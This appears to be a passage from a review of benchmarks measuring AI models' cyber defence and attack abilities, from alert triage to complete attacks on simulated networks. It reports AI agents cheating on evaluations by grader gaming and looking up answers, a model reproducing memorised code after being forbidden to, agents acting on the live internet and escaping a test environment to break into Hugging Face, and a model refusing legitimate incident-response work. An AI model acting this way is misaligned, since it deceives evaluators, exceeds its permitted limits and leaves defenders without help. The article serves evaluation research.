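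The Strategist's instructions may account for much of the improvement. They state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and that a scanning alert may be the only evidence, so finding no related events does not make it harmless. Nearly all the attack alerts in this test came from scanning. The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, and they do not list this advice among the things all the approaches share. Running Direct-Prompt with the same advice would show how much of AIDA's advantage comes from its design.

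There is some evidence that AIDA works beyond this recording. With the same instructions, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms on 337 alerts from a second staged attack, which was more varied and included password cracking and data theft. Performance also depends on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with downloadable weights, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

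### Two detection rules that beat every agent

Each alert in ALERT-BENCH names the detection rule that raised it. The paper's breakdown by rule raises a serious problem for the benchmark:

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection started | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
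| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A 400 error means that a web server rejected a request, and tools that scan websites for weaknesses tend to cause many of them. The first two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated only alerts from these two rules would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 96.9% and raised 12 false alarms.

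The filter's success shows that a high score on this sample is weak evidence of skill at investigation. An agent could do almost as well by treating every web-scanning alert as an attack, whatever its searches turned up. Comparing agents with the filter is unfair, though, because one can choose its two rules only after seeing the answers. The filter would also do badly on many real websites, where broken links and harmless web crawlers cause 400 errors all day.

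It also changes what the 40.4% means. The common approaches were mostly missing alerts about a scan of a web server. The benchmark labels these alerts as attacks because they belong to the staged campaign, but a sensible analyst might dismiss a single rejected request, since public web servers are scanned constantly and most scans lead nowhere.

Three of the five remaining attack alerts came from a scan of network services, and two came from an ordinary account gaining administrator rights, which is much closer to real damage than scanning. AIDA missed four of the five, including one of the two administrator alerts. Tsegai and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions from so few cases, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about performance on the alerts that matter most.

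Comparing agents with a simple baseline would make the results more informative. The baseline could measure how often each detection rule indicates an attack in one recording, then use those frequencies to triage another. Reporting each stage of the attack separately would also help, since the scan would no longer obscure the other stages.

### From error rates to a day's alerts

In the main ALERT-BENCH sample, 18% of the alerts belong to an attack. The share in a working SOC is usually far smaller, so precision there is much lower even if the agent's error rates stay the same.

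Suppose an organisation gets 20,000 alerts a day, 20 of which come from real attacks. With a recall of 96.9%, AIDA would raise about 19 true alarms. Its false-positive rate was 1.17% (12 out of 1,022), so it would also raise about 235 false alarms from the 19,980 harmless alerts. Its precision would be about 8% (19 out of 254), compared with 94.8% in the benchmark.

An estimate of 20 attack alerts in 20,000 may still be too high. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a real SOC in which only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks, which would be two a day in the example. The table gives the expected daily figures for both assumptions.

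| Assumed attack alerts, of 20,000 | System | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | AIDA | 19.4 | 235 | 7.6% |
| 20 | Direct-Prompt | 11.9 | 20 | 38% |
| 2 | AIDA | 1.9 | 235 | 0.8% |
| 2 | Direct-Prompt | 1.2 | 20 | 5.7% |

The false-alarm figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for AIDA's false-positive rate runs from 0.7% to 2.0%, or about 130 to 410 false alarms a day. Direct-Prompt's rate is even less certain because it comes from a single false alarm. The rates could also differ on another network, which would have different harmless activity and perhaps intruders who plant misleading text in the logs.

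AIDA could still be useful with a precision of 8%. It would reduce 20,000 alerts to about 254, which a team of analysts could read, and would miss less than one attack alert a day on average. Letting such a system act on its own verdicts would be much riskier. If it disconnected a machine from the network after every alarm, it would disconnect about 12 healthy machines for each one under attack.

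Benchmarks that report only a combined score can hide large differences in false alarms. Flynt tested ten models on 51 simulated days of company records, in which three employees posed a threat and 96.4% of the records were harmless. Some models reached equally accurate final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised along the way.

### Following uncertain leads

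Analysts sometimes start with a few suspicious events without knowing which ones matter. *APTInvestBench* tests this situation with attacks reconstructed from published reports and hidden among ordinary activity. The agent gets three leads, only one of which belongs to the attack. It searches the logs and writes a report on what the attacker did, citing the log records that support each claim.

The scoring checks whether those records are sufficient. For example, one record may show that a process with a certain ID created a file, and another may show which program had that ID. Neither record alone shows that the program created the file. About 70% of the attacker's actions can be established only by combining at least two records.

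GPT-6 Astra did best of the models for which the paper reports figures under full logging. Its searches returned sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, compared with 59.0% for MiniMax-M3. The searches that every agent had to run on its three leads returned enough for only 16.4%, so both models found much more through their own searches. Astra is also the most recent model tested in this section, and its result suggests that capability in this area has improved. But the measure counts the records that a search returned, whether or not the model understood them.

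Averaged over 11 models and seven logging conditions, the searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions, but the citations in the final reports supported only 25.0%. An analyst who received such a report would have to repeat part of the search to check it.

The logging conditions differ because organisations keep different records. When the agents had records from individual computers but no network logs, the share of actions supported by their reports fell by 1.6 percentage points. Yet the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs contained enough evidence for them, and supported other actions instead. Some of this turnover would probably occur if an agent investigated the same logs twice. A stable average score therefore does not mean that an agent will find the same parts of an attack each time.

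### Cleaning up a compromised machine

Once analysts confirm an intrusion, they need to work out everything the attacker changed and how to undo it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this task at Alibaba, using ten cloud machines that the researchers had attacked themselves. The agent gets a copy of the machine's disk, alerts from a security product, and the results of scans for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It must report what happened and write a plan for repairing the machine. Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions triggered alerts, so the agent has to find the rest on the disk.

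Experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each with a score for detection and usually one for planning. The table shows five of the 23 models.

| Model | Detection | Repair planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on one of the ten machines, and its averages cover only the other nine. If the refusal counted as zero, its detection score would be 71.1% and it would lose first place. An organisation in the middle of an incident would probably count it as zero.

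No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine. Their repair plans usually began correctly, for example by stopping a malicious program, but often left out later steps such as replacing stolen passwords. On average, models detected 58.8% of the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart or clean-up, compared with 75.4% of malicious files, processes and connections. Missing one of these mechanisms can undo the rest of the repair.

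The models still did far better than conventional scanning. Opus 4.7 scored 67.8% on the mechanisms for returning, compared with 2.1% for scanning. The models would therefore be useful assistants to an analyst who checks and completes their work.

The three language models that graded the reports included Opus 4.7, the top scorer. This is a weakness, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was also a judge and finished near the bottom. A larger limitation is that the agents only wrote repair plans, so the scores do not measure whether carrying out a plan would have removed the attacker or kept the machine's normal services running.

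### Raw logs with no alert

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents on threat hunting. Each agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing traces of real attack techniques, and had to report the exact time of each malicious event. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run.

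To pass the test set by Chona and colleagues, a model must find at least half the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour. They regard this as the minimum for working without supervision. No model passed. Opus 4.6 found at least half the events in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did not do so in any.

News coverage gives a much higher figure for what appears to be the same test. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 46%, and TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense* describes this as the average share of evidence found per category. Both figures can be right, because an average across categories counts each category equally, however few events it contains. An agent that finds one of two events in a rare category and 10 of 1,000 in a common one has found about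 1% of all the events, but averages 25.5% across the two categories. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives both kinds of figure, with a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of the events found.

A SOC would do better with these models than the 3.8% suggests. A few correctly identified events may be enough to reveal an intrusion, and analysts can then look for the rest. The agents could only query the database, whereas a real analyst also has alerts and other tools. The answer key derives from Sigma rules, detection rules in a widely used public format. An ordinary detection system running the same rules would presumably find most of the events, so the benchmark partly tests whether a model can rediscover what existing software already detects. It is a weaker test of finding intruders whom no rule describes, which is the main purpose of threat hunting.

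The makers also have a commercial interest in the result. Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, which offers AI agents for SOC work. According to TechIntelPro, Simbian says that models need a sophisticated harness and that its own methods reach 95% accuracy in customers' systems. That figure and the 3.8% measure different things on different data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the harness helps.

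A more structured procedure seems to help models. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) reports that models did better on 30 analysis tasks when they followed a fixed workflow than when they reasoned freely.

Models can also contribute to detection by writing the rules. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues gave agents reports about attackers' methods and tested the detection rules the agents wrote on simulated attacks against Linux and cloud systems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 models, at 0.637 out of 1. The score includes credit for good intermediate steps, so it is not the share of attacks that the rules caught. Writing rules may suit current models better than reading every log, because a rule can run on millions of records without calling the model again, and analysts can measure its false alarms on old logs before they switch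 it on.

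## What changes a score when the model stays the same

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. In 2026, Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking puzzles, and it solved 9.4% of them. After they verified their account with OpenAI, it solved 87.2%. Earlier comparisons showed that the harness explains some such differences. Scores also depend on how many attempts an agent gets, whether it has seen the answers before, whether it follows the rules, and its budget and permissions.

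### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The "pass@k" score counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and substituting a benchmark's average for p can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent averages 30% on a benchmark. If it has a 30% chance at every task, it would solve 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of the tasks in ten tries. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it would still solve only 30% in ten tries.

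Repeated runs added few successes in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), which tested an agent on 100 known Linux kernel flaws. The agent reproduced 56 flaws in its first run and 52 in its second, an average of 54%. If it had had a 54% chance of reproducing each flaw in every run, two runs would have reproduced about 79 flaws and three runs about 90. Two runs actually reproduced 63. A third run on the remaining flaws added one more, and further runs added none, which left 36 flaws never reproduced. Repetition helped only with the minority of flaws that the agent reproduced in some runs but not in others.

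*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how consistently four older models could break into the same machine, which ran three deliberately insecure services. Each model made 100 attempts, and full success meant breaking into all three services. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the observed rates.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% confidence interval | Chance of at least one in five runs |
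|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18–34% | 76% |

Three of these models look almost equally good when allowed five tries, although their single-run success rates range from 56% to 85%. Even 100 runs are not enough to tell the two middle models apart, and earlier studies typically used between one and ten, according to a survey that Erdem cites.

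Qwen often failed by declaring the job finished too early, and GPT-4o-mini often ran out of steps. All 39 of Claude's failures were runs cut short when Anthropic's service was overloaded, so Claude succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted. An early draft of the paper counted these interruptions as safety refusals. Because an outage tends to interrupt several runs in a row, the assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful for Claude. The target was easy and the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of current ability.

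Published scores differ in how many attempts they are based on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, and its appendix lists scores based on 1, 8, 12 and 16 attempts. OpenAI uses five attempts on ExploitBench. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, combines its model's results over three attempts on the same benchmark, according to the notes on the *GLM-5.3* model page. These scores are hard to compare unless developers also publish the single-attempt rate.

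Publishing the results of each attempt at each task would help even more, because it would show whether failures come from chance or a fixed limit. How to summarize those results depends on the use, since one success may be enough for an attacker but not for unattended repair.

### Prior exposure

When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, they usually publish the fix in the project's history with a note explaining it. Advisories, technical articles and sometimes working exploits follow. AI companies train models on public text and code, so a model's training data may include the solution to a benchmark task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes this from an agent looking up the solution during the test. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but does not remove what the model learned in training.

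Removing the evidence gives a rough measure of what a model remembers. In Kassianik and colleagues' Splunk exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra earned almost the same share of the points with logs and tools, at 91.4% and 92.1%. Without them, Sol still earned 50.5% and Terra 18.4%, so no single correction for prior exposure would fit every model. Subtracting 50.5 from 91.4 would not isolate Sol's skill, because Sol might have found some of the remembered answers in the logs anyway.

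One response is to test models on flaws that became public after their training ended, as OpenAI did with its 20 newer V8 vulnerabilities, but such a test goes out of date with each new model. Another is to keep the flaws private. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test based on flaws its writers had found themselves, one of which allowed account takeover at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on that test as well as on many public benchmarks, so memorised public answers are unlikely to explain its whole lead. However, outsiders cannot check the test's tasks, just as they cannot check BB Arena's labs.

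A third response is to insert new flaws into existing open-source code, as CWE-bench and ZeroDayBench do. These flaws have no published fix, but a model that remembers the original code may notice what has changed. Irregular found signs of this when it tested GLM-5.3 on inserted flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs the recalled code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so fewer than 80% may have depended on it. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

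This may have inflated the high scores on CWE-bench, though nobody has measured by how much. Rewriting the surrounding code, as PatchBench does, should reduce the problem. Writing the whole application from scratch, as Dahiya and colleagues did, should remove most of it, but such applications are likely to be smaller and simpler than software in real use.

### Breaking the rules of the test

Using remembered code broke no rule in that test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory. According to Pogorelec, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. An oracle that checks only the answer would count these runs as successes, but they don't show that the model could find the flaw in the permitted way or that it would follow a restriction.

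Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two kinds of cheating that CAISI found in its own records. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic check without doing the intended task. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and in at least 4.8% of attempts at CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench. In the CVE-Bench cases, agents knocked the target server offline without using the intended flaw.

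Even 4.8% can matter, because it is a share of all attempts, including failures. On a benchmark where agents succeed in a quarter of attempts, 4.8% of attempts would be nearly a fifth of the successes. CAISI's records are from 2025 and earlier, and later models may differ.

Attempts to cheat are more common than successful cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search the records of its security tests for attempts to cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

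Some of these attempts affect systems outside the test. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times during 122 attempts at two security challenges in July 2026, according to an AISI paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). AISI knows of no resulting harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, the same summer, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

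When a model solves a task by cheating, evaluators can count the result as a pass, which overstates the skill being tested, or as a failure, which may understate it because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task gives the cleanest result, but it costs money and makes older scores less comparable.

Whichever they choose, they first have to notice the cheating. AISI manually reviews records before publishing a capability score, and believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results. CAISI recommends using AI tools to search the records, since spot checks can miss rare events. It also recommends describing the review method alongside the score. In at least one of its tests, Z.ai let GLM-5.3 reach only the websites needed to install basic tools.

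Evaluators should also publish the rate of rule-breaking as a separate result. A platform has to stay within limits on what it may do, so an agent that gets the right answer by ignoring them has failed part of the job.

### What the agent may spend

Kassianik and colleagues compared attack and defence at fixed levels of spending. They tested attack on 39 Cybench puzzles, with three runs of each, and defence on the Splunk questions. Agents could spend up to $2.10 per run. The researchers then rescored the finished runs, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. The table gives the scores at both limits.

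| Model | Attack puzzles | Defence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

The paper concludes that extra spending helps much more with attack puzzles than with investigations. The table supports this less firmly than it first appears. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and the smallest gains for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came where the model was already above 90% and had little room to improve. The best evidence for the conclusion is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had plenty of room to improve on the defence questions but rose only to 73.9% even with a $4.20 limit.

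The proposed explanation is still plausible. An agent working on a puzzle can see when an attempt has failed and try again, but an agent that has overlooked the important field in a log may spend the extra money searching in the wrong place. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also finds that larger budgets help most where agents can check their own work.

Solving additional puzzles can cost much more than the average suggests. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved puzzle under the lower limit and $1.45 under the higher one, which works out to about $4.60 for each additional puzzle solved. These figures exclude the time people would spend checking the results. The agents also had no information about their budgets, and some might have worked more economically with it.

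Evaluators often limit tokens instead of dollars. In AISI's set of short security tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. A low limit therefore makes these tasks look impossible. Low limits mostly affect longer tasks, because AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

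AISI summarises ability as a time horizon, here the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the set took 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Progress also appears faster at the higher limit because newer models make better use of large token budgets. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

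AISI's remedy is to publish the score at a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A security team could use the same results to see what score to expect at its own budget.

### Refusals and disabled safeguards

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on the Cybench puzzles because it refused 106 of 117 runs. It solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 before using any tool and scored zero. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense for measuring how useful a model is to the person running the test, but Fable 5's zero is not a sensible measure of its ability.

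Sol's score rose to 87.2% after the researchers' account was verified, but other things may have changed at the same time. Its score on the defence questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on both tests. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the differences to verification alone, though it is probably why so many refusals disappeared.

Evaluators often turn off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. AISI says it disables the AI companies' security filters for this reason, and that these test conditions do not reflect how the models are released to the public. The scores are relevant to what people could do with privileged access or by defeating the safeguards, but they do not predict what an ordinary customer would get, as the blocked GPT-5.5 runs on ExploitGym showed.

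This complicates comparisons between closed models and those with downloadable weights. US and UK government evaluators tested Kimi K3, whose weights are public, on ExploitBench, and it did not run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. This is a fair comparison of ability, but it understates the risk from anonymous users of Kimi K3 relative to closed models, because someone who downloads a model has no company filter to get past.

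Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 runs on the defence questions, though it still earned 88.4% of the points. A complete report would give the score with safeguards on and off, the number of refusals, the date and the account's access level. It would also count service failures separately, to avoid errors like Erdem's mislabelled outage.

### When leading models approach full marks

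Stanford's AI Index warned in 2026 that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating within months (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public security benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company regarded the tests as "useless" (Constantin, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, 2026). His verdict fits several older benchmarks but goes too far, because scores on ExploitGym were still low in 2026.

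The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague and treated 95% as the maximum. The security company NSFOCUS has since reported 95.02% with one attempt per task, and TrendAI's score is 97.0%. Either the maximum is higher than Epoch AI estimated, or some passes came from flaws other than the intended ones, as in Ding and Wu's audit. ExploitGym's researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws in that benchmark can be exploited. If the true figure is 65%, Claude Mythos Preview's score of 17.5% was about 27% of the maximum possible.

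Near a benchmark's ceiling, chance alone can account for the order of the leading models. Z.ai's CyberGym figures, reported in 凤凰网's *实测GLM-5.3* (2026), are 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,507 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 84% extends nearly two percentage points either way. OpenAI's leaderboard entry for Sol is 84.5%, which would tie it with GLM-5.3.

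A harder test can show differences between models that are less visible on a saturated one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%.

Saturated tests still have uses. They can compare small, cheap models, which matter because many more people can afford to run them. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles, while GLM 4.7 Flash solved 25.6%. Evaluators can also make an old test harder by reducing the token budget. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon, according to ITPro. And when a model is known to be able to solve nearly every task, a sudden low score, like Sol's 9.4%, is a useful measurement of its safeguards.

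## Complete attacks on simulated networks

A single exploit rarely gives intruders what they came for. It might give them access to a receptionist's laptop when the files they want are on a server that the laptop cannot reach. To reach it, they must learn how the network is laid out, take over more machines or accounts, and use what they find on each to get to the next. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can do this without help.

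### What a range adds

In a single task, the evaluators have already chosen the target and usually the flaw. In a simulated network, the agent has many machines and a goal many steps away, and must decide where to start. It has to keep track of what it learns, because a password found in the first hour may only become useful in the tenth, on a different machine. It also has to notice when an approach isn't working.

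AISI builds its ranges as chains of vulnerabilities for an attacker who already has access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain. With an independent 90% chance of getting past each step, it would finish all 32 only 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need a 96% chance at each step. These per-step chances include getting past a step after retrying or finding another route. A range therefore tests both an agent's skill at each step and its ability to recover from failure.

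### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

When AISI allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. But the best single run by any of the seven models compared completed only 22 steps.

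In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, equal to the earlier models' best run. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, more than half of the range's 32.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, which suggests that the gains were not limited to one company's models (dig.watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos and used a second range, Cooling Tower, which requires a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The table gives the number of complete attacks reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

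| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet it was harder for models, so the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate difficulty. The table is also based on few attempts. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is 31% to 83%, so the newer version's apparently doubled success rate on The Last Ones could be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The newer tests allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit.

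These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent could search every machine without hiding its activity, which on a real network might end the attack within minutes. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that models may soon saturate such passive ranges and that evaluators should add active defenders.

RAND also saw one model save time and money by exploiting the progress another model had left behind on a target. Evaluators therefore need to reset a range completely between runs. Organisations that clean up an intrusion only partly face a similar risk, because the next intruder may start where the last one stopped.

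### Zero Energy

AISI next built a more secure network, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months.

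Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in having no planted route. Designers of the earlier range included a series of weaknesses that led to the goal, so an agent could safely assume that a way through existed. Zero Energy's designers tried to follow good defensive practice, so any route would be one they had missed. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit such a route autonomously.

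The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the two Astra models' success rates extend down to 76% and 74%, respectively, but both succeeded much more consistently than any model had on The Last Ones in the spring.

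Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Much of the press coverage led with the time and cost of the single fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to comparing the model's five hours with humans' five months. The humans spent those months building the network, not attacking it, so the comparison does not show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

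Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the result. The range was also new, nobody had planted a solution that could have leaked, and the models had no internet access.

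AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the results do not show how OpenAI's models compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real company

The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test cannot show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or caused damage on a live network. A median of 15.4 hours would give a team that works day and night time to notice the attack and respond. A company whose analysts work only office hours might lose most of that time. Detection is far from certain in either case, given the uneven results on alert triage.

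AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. Results on Zero Energy are therefore weak evidence about whether models can break in from the internet. The Last Ones does not test this either, because it also starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. The next version of Zero Energy will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

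The range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a larger network offers an attacker more ways in but takes longer to explore. The lack of real users is particularly important because they can be tricked into giving away passwords, but can also notice that something is wrong and report it.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November with the safeguards off, as in many of the exploit tests. OpenAI told The Guardian that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work. Approved security users can apply for a version that refuses less, though OpenAI still monitors it.

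AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' abilities in that network, because better prompting or a larger budget could only help. But the models might do worse against a real company, because Zero Energy had no defender who could stop an otherwise successful attack by disconnecting a compromised machine in the second hour.

### How hardened is a hardened target?

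OpenAI's safety rules rate a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and execute new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the Critical rating, and the second condition closely matches what the models did in Zero Energy.

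Whether they fully met it depends on what "hardened" means. Zero Energy had stronger controls than The Last Ones and an expert-reviewed design, so it was surely hardened compared with AISI's earlier ranges. But many organisations would count monitoring and response as part of hardening, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond.

Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra more cautiously because it observed no success against fully hardened targets. The 226 challenges described earlier make up Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which groups them by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

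Below the Elite level, Irregular's difficulty predictions were a poor guide to how well models did. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Human experts may be judging difficulty by how long the work would take them, which isn't necessarily what limits a model. This is another reason to be cautious about labels such as "hardened", and about AISI's description of Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones, a difference AISI cannot quantify.

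One of Irregular's case studies shows that a successful exploit can fall short of a complete attack. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox for this challenge. Normally, an attacker would need a second flaw to control anything outside the sandbox.

### The same models on parts and wholes

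AISI's ranges show that models can complete long attacks, but they don't directly compare how models do on separate skills with how they do on a whole attack. Irregular's other two suites come closer to that comparison. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks in three groups: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. CyScenarioBench contains ten multi-stage scenarios in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The table gives average success rates.

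| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
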